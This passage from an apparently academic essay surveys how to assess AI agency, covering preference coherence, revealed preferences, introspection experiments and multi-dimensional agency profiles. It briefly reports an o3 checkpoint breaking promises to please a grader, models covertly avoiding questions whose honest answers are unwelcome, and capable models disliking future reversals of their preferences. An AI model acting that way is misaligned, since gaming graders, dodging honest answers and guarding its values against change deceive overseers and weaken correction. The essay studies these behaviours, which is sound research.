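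Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them coherent. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose an AI system makes each choice using one of three rankings, picked at random with equal probability. From best to worst, the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the time, the system will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered each pair. Its overall preferences form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. Majority voting among people can produce cycles in the same way.

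In the driverless-car dilemma, the best-fitting number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for people. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament whose members have different values. The comparison works less well for the question of which isotope has the longer half-life. Qwen 2.5 14B seemed to use about 4.5 rankings there, which must reflect different ways of guessing, because half-lives aren't a matter of values.

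If this explanation is right, the result depends on which candidate the assessor has chosen. The weights could be incoherent while each conversation is coherent. An assessor could test this by asking for all the comparisons in one conversation, then repeating the whole set in each of several new conversations.

### Choices with consequences

A model can state a preference without acting on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models act on their choices between tasks. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between two questions, answering the one it chose each time. In another, it made 720 choices between two pieces of professional work, beginning the one it chose each time.

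The models had clear preferences. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Nearly every model's favourite questions invited the kind of reflective essay that models write when they can write anything.

More capable models had fewer cycles among the questions (a correlation of −0.67). This trend is less secure than it looks, because some of the weaker models strongly favoured either the first option or the second, whatever it was. Without those models, the correlation fell to −0.60 for the questions and to −0.25 for the professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right about the definition, but if the cause is a habit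 of picking the first option, the trend may show only that capable models have fewer such habits.

A model's ranking of outcomes can also be coherent without affecting how hard the model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

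| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well with no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome with no stated outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal improved the models' work, so they could have done better without it. The results for harmful outcomes show that they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Yet their own rankings made no detectable difference to their work. The models may still have preferences, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard for two charities while preferring one. But an assessor can't assume that a ranking measured in forced choices will predict a model's effort.

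### Coherence when outcomes are uncertain

Researchers can test completeness and transitivity using a model's preferences over guaranteed outcomes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models weigh probabilities properly by giving four of them medical cases. For each case, a model stated the probability that the patient was ill and, separately, chose whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

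Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing illness and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If the probability is 0.6, the expected penalty for diagnosing illness falls to 0.4, so the model should diagnose it. The researchers looked for the penalties that would best explain each model's decisions, and also asked the model what penalties it would use.

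| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it reported | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from them | The same, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and it is easy to find costs that explain a constant answer. The final column is more impressive, but the inferred costs changed when the prompt included a probability, and the models then acted as if deferring had a higher cost. They were more coherent within each version of the task than across versions.

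Reasoning before answering seems to help models satisfy the axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four axioms and found that those that reasoned first complied more often. Reasoning may also change what a model prefers. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, a model that maximises its expected winnings takes the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B roughly maximised its expected winnings. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured choices that models made with a single token, before any reasoning, and found that every model in its sample was averse to risk. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an assessor should still test a model in the mode in which people will use it.

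When Tak and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-4B to show fear, it stopped gambling altogether, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore stay fairly coherent even when a few words in the prompt change its preferences.

### Desires about desires

None of these tests measures whether a system can judge its own preferences. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that Harry Frankfurt considered second-order volitions essential to being a person. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. It is more specific than a second-order desire, which is any desire about a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if she wants to feel their craving in order to understand them but doesn't want it to make her take the drug.

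Frankfurt called a being without second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants most, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. An agent that only maximises expected utility would be a wanton, however coherent its choices were.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. If the smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes conflicts with her craving, it is unclear why the wish should count as her own view and the craving as something that merely happens to her. Adding a third-order desire would raise the same question.

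Christine Korsgaard's account avoids this regress by treating reflection as a question about reasons. In her view, a self-conscious being can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. A thirsty hiker, unlike a thirsty dog, can notice that her thirst inclines her to finish the water and ask whether it justifies doing so when her companion has had none. If she decides it doesn't, she treats his need as a reason and commits herself to giving similar needs similar weight in future.

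Drawing on Korsgaard, Dung proposes that beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons are enough for intentional agency. To reflect in this way, a system would have to represent its reasons as reasons, which takes a good deal of metacognition (thought about one's own thoughts). This seems too much to demand of every intentional agent, because a dog that fetches its lead to get a walk appears to act on a belief and a desire without reviewing either. The abilities Dung describes are a better guide to reflective and rational agency.

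### Revising a goal when its rationale fails

Ward wrote in 2025 that he knew of no evaluation of whether AI systems can reflect on and change their goals. Long and colleagues describe Voyager and the residents of Smallville as metacognitive because they reflect on their thoughts and experiences, but this reflection mostly helps them pursue the goals they already have.

One possible test gives an agent a goal together with a rationale, then refutes the rationale. The goal must not be a mere means to something else the agent is pursuing, because any competent planner drops a means that no longer works. Suppose an agent's task is to increase the time people spend on an app, and its instructions explain that time on the app shows how much people enjoy it. The assessor could compare its responses to three messages:

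| Message | Agent that responds to reasons | Agent that only pursues the goal | Agent that gives in to any objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who spend the most time on the app enjoy it least | Questions the goal | Carries on | Drops the goal |
| Many people dislike the app's logo | Carries on | Carries on | Drops the goal |
| A colleague says the goal is wrong but gives no reason | Carries on, or asks why | Carries on | Drops the goal |

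The last two messages matter as much as the first, because a model that abandons its goal after the first message may simply be easy to influence. Arike and colleagues found that agents drifted from their goals under pressure, and Okcu and colleagues could often change a model's move by adding one sentence to its reasoning.

An agent might also accept the refutation but keep pursuing the goal because it thinks its employer should decide whether to change it. That would still be a response to a reason. The assessor should therefore check whether the agent tells anyone about the problem, and should include a version of the test in which the agent is allowed to change the goal.

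### Keeping a principle when it is costly

An agent can also have reasons to stick to a principle. The test is whether it still follows the principle when it would gain by breaking it. The late o3 checkpoint failed this test badly, since it usually broke its promise when it believed that doing so would please the grader.

A system can also avoid situations in which acting on a principle would put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which they call covert sycophancy. The effect was about as strong as such a question losing 86% of comparisons with otherwise similar questions. Avoiding a question isn't lying, and a tactful person might do the same, but it means that a model can have a good record of honesty partly because it avoids the hard cases. An assessor should therefore assign the questions.

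An agent that acts on a principle must also apply it according to its purpose. Persistence alone doesn't show this, because a filter that blocks every message containing a certain word will do so whatever the consequences. Suppose a coding agent refuses to delete files without permission because someone might need them. It should keep refusing even when deletion would save an hour of work, but it need not ask before deleting an empty file that it created by mistake a minute ago.

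### Do reports of inner states track those states?

An agent can hardly judge whether its reasons for acting are good if it doesn't know what they are. The medical cases give reason to doubt that AI systems know theirs. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, the costs it reported matched only 24.2% of its decisions, while choosing at random among the three actions would have matched a third. Other self-reports are more accurate. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues that Ward describes, models that had learned to make risky decisions could say that they did so, although their training examples never mentioned this tendency.

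A model may produce a true report about its own state without looking inward, just as people sometimes learn they are angry from the tone of their own voice. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to rule this out with a method called concept injection. Researchers find a pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. They can check the model's report because they know which concept they added.

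*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which the injected concept was text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported noticing what seemed to be an injected thought, and it identified the concept. In trials without an injection, it said it detected nothing. The timing matters because the model reported the injection before the concept had affected its text in a way that could have given the answer away. According to the paper, other details in such replies may still be made up.

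According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected only about 20% of injections, and they did best when the injection came about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists the four criteria that Lindsey set for introspection:

- Accuracy. The report is true.
- Grounding. The report depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
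- Internality. The model does not learn about the state by reading its own output.
- Metacognitive representation. The model represents the state as its own state before reporting it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers inject the pattern for "bread" into a model and it starts to talk about bread, the injection has affected its words directly. A report of an injected thought is better evidence, because the pattern for bread has nothing to do with the idea of an injection. But a simpler explanation is that the injection makes the conversation so far look improbable to the model, which then reports that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald examined this possibility when they repeated the experiment with open-weight models in 2026. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that they found evidence that detecting an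 injection and identifying the concept depend on separate mechanisms. The models could often tell that something was wrong but made up the concept.

Prompts also have a large effect. *Latent Introspection* found signs of detection in open-weight models from two families. Giving Llama 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, but similar information helped a Qwen model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) made guessing easier to spot with a prompt that says half of the trials contain an injection and requires the model to answer 1 for "no" or 2 for "yes". Guessing should then be right half the time.

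These experiments are evidence that models have a limited and unreliable ability to notice unusual internal states. Noticing the concept of bread doesn't show that a model knows what it wants or can judge whether that preference is good. An experiment closer to rational agency could use the direction that Gilg and colleagues found, which tracks how much a model favours a task. Researchers could use it to strengthen the model's preference for writing phishing emails, then ask which task the model now favours. If the model reported the change, called the new preference bad and declined to act on it, that would be evidence of all three abilities. A control run would have to show that the model doesn't also disown preferences the researchers have left alone.

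### Do the two meanings form one ladder?

A system can choose coherently without governing itself by reasons, or the reverse, so the two are not a lower and a higher level of rational agency. For example, R-Max, the learner that compares sequences of actions, can choose coherently in a simple environment but cannot question the reward it pursues.

The opposite case is common among people. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, about choices like these:

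| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people, including Savage, choose option 1 in the first question and option 2 in the second. No utilities can explain both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.89 × U($1 million), so 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million). The second choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is less than 0.10 × U($5 million).

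When Savage saw that his answers to Allais's choice problem violated the independence axiom, he decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Allais also considered the conflict, but concluded that the axiom was wrong. Both men assessed their preferences by reasons, though only Savage's preferences ended up satisfying independence.

Savage's case shows that reflection can lead to coherence, which may be part of why models that reason before answering comply better with the axioms. Coherence can also work against reflection. An agent that only maximises expected utility judges a proposed change in its utilities by its current utilities, so the change will usually look bad. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they included outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later be reversed. More capable models tended to dislike the larger reversals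 more. These were stated preferences, and the researchers do not claim that models actively resist such changes. People also dislike the thought of losing their deepest values. To tell whether a model is protecting its values or has reasons for them, an assessor would have to vary the cause of the reversal, using a good argument in some cases and an accident in training in others.

A change of mind can also look like incoherence. Someone who pays to swap A for B, hears a good argument and then pays to swap back ends up with A and less money, just like the victim of a money pump. An assessor should therefore measure a system's preferences before and after presenting an argument, and look for cycles only within each set of answers.

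## Drawing the line between levels

Tests may show that an agent gives up small rewards for larger ones, stops working for outcomes that have lost their value and never questions its instructions. Whether this makes it a minimal or an intentional agent depends on where the line between the two is drawn, and on whether there is a good reason to draw it there.

A line between levels of agency is principled if it marks a difference that explains many others, as the line between water and ice does. When water cools past 0°C, it hardens, expands and stops flowing. Nothing comparable happens when a warm day becomes a hot one, so there is less reason to draw a line there.

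### Four proposed breaks

| Proposed break | Just below it | Just above it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | A learner that counts only its immediate payoff | A Q-learner, which passes credit back to earlier actions | The system can learn to accept less now in order to get more later. |
| Model-based control | The same Q-learner, which stores one value per action | R-Max, which learns what each action leads to | The system can drop an action as soon as its outcome loses value, without retrying it. |
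| Belief that combines freely with many desires | A planner whose model predicts only the score in its game | A Smallville resident that uses a neighbour's allergy to choose a cake and, later, a restaurant | The system can use what it knows for a goal it has never had before. |
| Reflection on reasons | Voyager, which changes plans that fail but keeps its final goal | An agent that questions its goal when it learns that the reason for the goal is false | An argument can change what the system aims at, not just how it gets there. |

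The first break is fairly sharp. A learner with a discount factor γ of 0 ignores later rewards, while one with any higher γ takes them into account, which is a difference in kind. The learner's behaviour may not show this difference, however. In the two-step example, action X gave a reward of 1, and action Y gave nothing but led to a reward of 10, so a learner values Y at 10γ. If γ is 0.05, Y is worth 0.5 and the learner still chooses X, as it would if γ were 0. An assessor could tell the two learners apart by raising the later reward to 30, which would make Y worth 1.5 to the learner with γ = 0.05.

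The requirement that the sensitivity be learned is less sharp. Butlin and Dung both exclude hard-wired responses to instrumental value. Dung does so because he thinks planning contributes to agency only if it is flexible, but he requires only that a system be able to learn some of these relations for itself. One learned relation among a thousand built-in ones would seem to be enough, and it is hard to believe that a single relation matters so much.

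Model-based control is a less clear boundary, because one system can combine it with habit. Kool et al. (2018) describe how habit and planning compete, with the benefits of planning weighed against the effort it takes, and how they can also cooperate. Suppose a system values each action at *w* times its planned value plus 1 − *w* times its stored value. When food pellets become worthless, the lever that delivers them has a planned value of 0 but keeps its stored value of 1, so its overall value is 1 − *w*. A lever that delivers sugar water is still worth 1. If *w* is 0.8, the pellet lever is worth 0.2 and the system will avoid it. If *w* is 0.05, the pellet lever is worth 0.95, and a system that chooses with a little randomness will press both levers almost equally often. No value of *w* between these two is an obvious point at which model-based control begins.

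*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that a model-free learner can have intent without planning, even if it works like "system 1", a common name for fast, automatic thinking. This matters because some definitions of deception require intent. Under those definitions, if only planners could have intent, a model-free sales program that had learned to mislead customers would not be deceiving them. Both sides can agree that if misleading customers stopped being rewarded, the program would keep doing it until it learned otherwise from experience. They disagree about whether that kind of state should be called "intent".

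The third break makes a large difference to how much a system has to learn. Suppose it has 20 possible actions and 10 possible goals. If it stores a value for every action under every goal, it needs 200 values, and an eleventh goal requires 20 more. If it stores what each action leads to separately from what it wants, it needs 20 facts and 10 goals, and an eleventh goal adds only one item. But a system might use a fact for three of its goals, or for seven, and no number of goals marks the point where the fact becomes a belief. People also fail to use what they know, like someone who knows that the library is closed on Mondays and goes there on a Monday.

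Reflection requires a new kind of representation, because the system must represent its reasons as reasons, whereas dropping a failing plan only requires information about the plan. Reflection also comes in degrees, since an agent might question its minor goals but never its major ones, as many people do. The agent just above this break in the table is imaginary, because there is little evidence yet that any AI system belongs there.

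The breaks also do not have to come in a fixed order, so giving each system a single level can hide how systems differ. A capable chatbot can apply one probability estimate to many different decisions, which is some evidence of belief, but its learned sensitivity to instrumental value may not extend beyond a single reply. R-Max has that sensitivity and plans ahead, but its information may be too unstructured to count as belief.

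### Profiles instead of levels

Dung's alternative is an agency profile with a separate score for each of five dimensions:

| Dimension | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing a goal to the system helps to predict it. | It predicts the outcomes of its actions and chooses by their value. |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without anyone activating it. | It also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. |
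| Efficacy | It acts on a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and helps. | It achieves its goals in the physical world without help or monitoring. |
| Planning | It has learned to take instrumental value into account. | It makes coherent plans over long periods. |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs that guide what it does. | It can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. |

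Goal-directedness comes first because Dung holds that a system without any of it scores zero on the other four dimensions. A robot that chose its movements at random would start moving by itself and might knock things over without help, but it would do so without any purpose. The other four are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the others.

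Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven capacities. A household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked, which is one of their examples, would use them all:

1. Representation. It keeps track of what is in the fridge and what it could do about it.
2. Goal-directedness. It uses its time and energy to keep the kitchen stocked.
3. Expectation. It estimates how useful each available action would be, such as ordering milk today.
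4. Decision-making. It selects an action by comparing these estimates, and starts it.
5. Planning and self-monitoring. It carries out a sequence of actions and checks its progress.
6. Learning. If the milk runs out sooner than it expected, it revises its expectations.
7. Autonomy. It does all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton call these capacities a functional kind because they work together to make certain tasks possible. Without expectations, for example, the robot could not be surprised that the milk had run out, so it would have nothing to learn from. A list of scores can miss whether the capacities work together. If one program wrote excellent plans and another carried out actions, with no connection between them, the pair would have both capacities, but the plans would never affect what happened.

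A system doesn't need all seven capacities to have some agency. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim toward light, avoid threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent with a low profile, unlike a grain of sand that drifts along the same path. A motion-sensitive light switch, which only responds to a stimulus in a fixed way, has hardly any agency. Chai and Railton do not say how many capacities a system needs, so their account of agency as a functional kind explains why the capacities belong together but doesn't draw an exact line around agents.

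Other researchers choose different dimensions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and do not require human-like mental states. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want to measure agency separately from intelligence. They propose starting with preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, but have yet to test these dimensions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists the attributes that 21 works ascribe to agentic AI and finds that even works that discuss similar abilities often name them differently.

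The right choice depends partly on what the profile is for. A regulator needs to know about a system's efficacy, because it affects how much harm the system can do. But efficacy is very weak evidence of whether the system has beliefs or desires. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, scores low on Dung's efficacy dimension although she can still believe, plan and reflect.

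### Why a profile gives no single ranking

Suppose system A scores 0.9 for planning and 0.2 for autonomy, while system B scores 0.4 and 0.6. These figures are invented, as are the weights:

| Weight for planning | Weight for autonomy | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

A ranks higher than B if planning has a weight above about 0.44, and lower if the weight is below that. The scores don't determine this weight. Dung therefore accepts the unqualified claim that one system has more agency than another only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

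Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show how often this rule gives an answer. They rated four systems, most of them now outdated, on scales from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no fixed order. For instance, the car is more autonomous than Claude, but Claude can do more kinds of task. Adding up the ratings would not settle the order, because a step from 2 to 3 in autonomy need not be the same size as a step from 2 to 3 in generality.

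Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a profile changes when developers add tools or memory, or use the model in a new setting. The profile therefore describes a particular deployed system rather than the model inside it.

### Thresholds and middle positions

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that AI systems can have agent-like qualities but think that having these is categorically different from being an agent. Their main reason is that people treat agents differently. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables learns to expect this and stops leaving mugs there. People rely on machines but do not trust them. If language models were agents like us, people could give them responsibilities and let them act unsupervised, whereas systems that are merely agent-like would still need fail-safes.

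One proposed threshold requires a system to develop new goals from its own history. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may go on to try this on every object it finds. Coscientist, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to design and run chemistry experiments, did not meet this threshold because it had four fixed tools and its memory was reset after each experiment.

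The cat is an awkward example for Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, since it is an agent and its owner moves the mugs because she does not trust it. Whether a system needs fail-safes depends on how reliable it is and how much harm it could do. A system that forms its own goals may need more of them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are right that people have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to let an agent change a patient's prescription. But a hospital can set a cut-off for this without assuming that agency begins there, just as a country can set a minimum driving age without assuming that people change on that birthday.

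In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that Davidson's narrow notion of agency excludes all current AI systems, while the broad notion of Barandiaran and colleagues includes them all, so neither can be used to distinguish a humanoid robot from diagnostic software. He proposes a scale with these notions at its ends and steps between them.

One of Longin's steps is a minimal theory of mind, the ability to track what others are doing without representing their beliefs as beliefs. If a woman puts her keys in a drawer and someone moves them while she is out, a system with this ability registers where she last encountered them and expects her to look in the drawer. Longin thinks that ordinary AI systems lack this ability but that designers could build it into a system that combines explicit rules with learning.

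His argument depends on a loose reading of the broad notion. He counts a system as having its own boundary if its hardware or software is distinct from its surroundings, and its own norms if someone has programmed it with a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues require both to come from the system's own activity, and Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail this test. Theory of mind is also an odd choice for a middle step, because a solitary animal could have beliefs about where its food is without tracking what another animal has seen. Model-based control is a better candidate, because predicting and valuing outcomes is part of what separates acting on beliefs and desires from merely pursuing a goal.

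### What more research could settle

If two assessors disagree about whether a coding agent has beliefs, they can find out why by imagining that they have a complete record of its training, internal workings and behaviour.

- If the record would settle the question, their problem is missing evidence. Research can remove this problem by testing more checkpoints, for example, or by changing the agent's internal states. It may not always succeed, because a developer may have deleted the checkpoints.
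- If each assessor would still be confident of a different answer, they disagree about the concept. Keshet denies that language models have genuine agency because he thinks their intentionality is only derived, and a better score on a devaluation test would not change his mind. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents, while many disciplines treat deliberation with a model of the world as a hallmark of agency. Experiments alone cannot settle such disputes, but they can show which concept explains more. Biologists did something similar when they found that whales have more in common with other mammals than with fish.
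- If both assessors would hesitate, the case is vague. The record might show that the agent can use about half of its information for new goals. Further research could make that figure more precise, but could not show that half is enough for belief. The assessors should report the figure.

Some conceptual disputes disappear when people say what kind of agency they mean. Fourie (2026) argues in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that profiles leave open which type of agency a system has. Fourie distinguishes types by whether the agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company has legal agency because it can sign contracts and be party to lawsuits, whether or not it has beliefs. The law could in principle treat an AI system similarly without anyone deciding whether it is a moral agent, though Fourie classes this as controversial.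 An assessor should state which concept of agency a verdict is based on, just as they should state their choice of frame.

### Combining the results of several tests

Where the problem is missing evidence, an assessor can combine results with Bayes' rule. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For independent tests,

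odds after the tests = odds before the tests × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose an assessor initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a coding agent chooses its actions by predicting their outcomes. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these ratios.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.30 |
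| The agent passes a devaluation test | 3 | 0.56 |
| It passes a contingency degradation test | 2 | 0.72 |
| A probe finds the predicted outcome in its activations | 1.5 | 0.79 |

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but the agent might have passed both behavioural tests because it recognised the experiments from its training text. If the second pass adds no evidence, its ratio is 1 and the final probability is only about 0.66. If it adds a little, with a ratio of 1.3, the probability is about 0.71. A second test is more informative if it could fail for different reasons, so an assessor should choose one like that rather than a reworded version of the first.

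Failing a test can change the probability more than passing it. A ratio of 3 might mean that 90% of systems with the ability pass the test, as do 30% of those without it. The ratio for failing is then 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14, which would reduce the original probability of 0.3 to about 0.06. An assessor who leaves out failed tests can therefore make a weak case look strong.

The assessor needs a separate calculation for each claim, because evidence that an agent plans may not show that it can question its goals. A probability of 0.79 means that the agent probably has the ability, not that it has 79% of it, so it is not the same as a score in a profile.

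### Five systems compared

The table below rates five systems on Dung's dimensions. The game learner is DQN, which learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, and the planning game player is MuZero. The chatbot has no tools or lasting memory, and the coding agent is one of the strongest available in late 2026. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence about such systems, not measurements.

| | Thermostat | Simple game learner | Planning game player | Plain chatbot | Long-running coding agent |
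|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal. It keeps a room at a set temperature. | Low. It pursues a high score through stored values. | High within its games. It predicts and values outcomes. | Moderate. Its goals can change with the prompt. | High during a task, though it may be unclear which goal it is pursuing. |
| Autonomy | Low. It acts unprompted but learns nothing. | Moderate. It learns to play by playing. | Moderate. It also learns a model of the game. | Low. It has learned a great deal but waits for a prompt. | Moderate to high. It works alone for long periods once someone sets the task. |
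| Efficacy | Moderate. It heats a real room, but does nothing else. | Low. It acts only in a virtual world. | Low, for the same reason. | None without a person to act on its replies. | High on computers, depending on its permissions. |
| Planning | None | Minimal. It has learned what pays off later. | High, but only within its games. | Low to moderate, mostly within one reply. | High. It can finish tasks that take a person days. |
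| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed. It may act for reasons in a weak sense. | Some evidence of beliefs, little of reflection. | Some evidence of beliefs, little that it can judge its own goals. |
| Main source of doubt | The concept: is this enough for agency? | The concept: can a score chosen by designers be its goal? | The concept: is planning enough for having reasons? | Vagueness: how stable must its beliefs and goals be? | Missing evidence: which goals did its training produce? |

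The planning game player's rating is disputed because Butlin and Dung disagree about acting for reasons. The coding agent's high rating for goal-directedness applies only within a task, because its goal may not persist when the prompt changes.

By Dung's rule, the planning game player has more agency than the simple one, and the coding agent has more than the chatbot. But the planning game player does not have more agency than the thermostat, because only the thermostat affects the physical world. Most people would still consider the game player the more sophisticated agent. Efficacy also depends heavily on what people allow a system to do. If a developer stopped the coding agent from running programs or editing files, its efficacy would fall to the chatbot's level, even though its weights had not changed.
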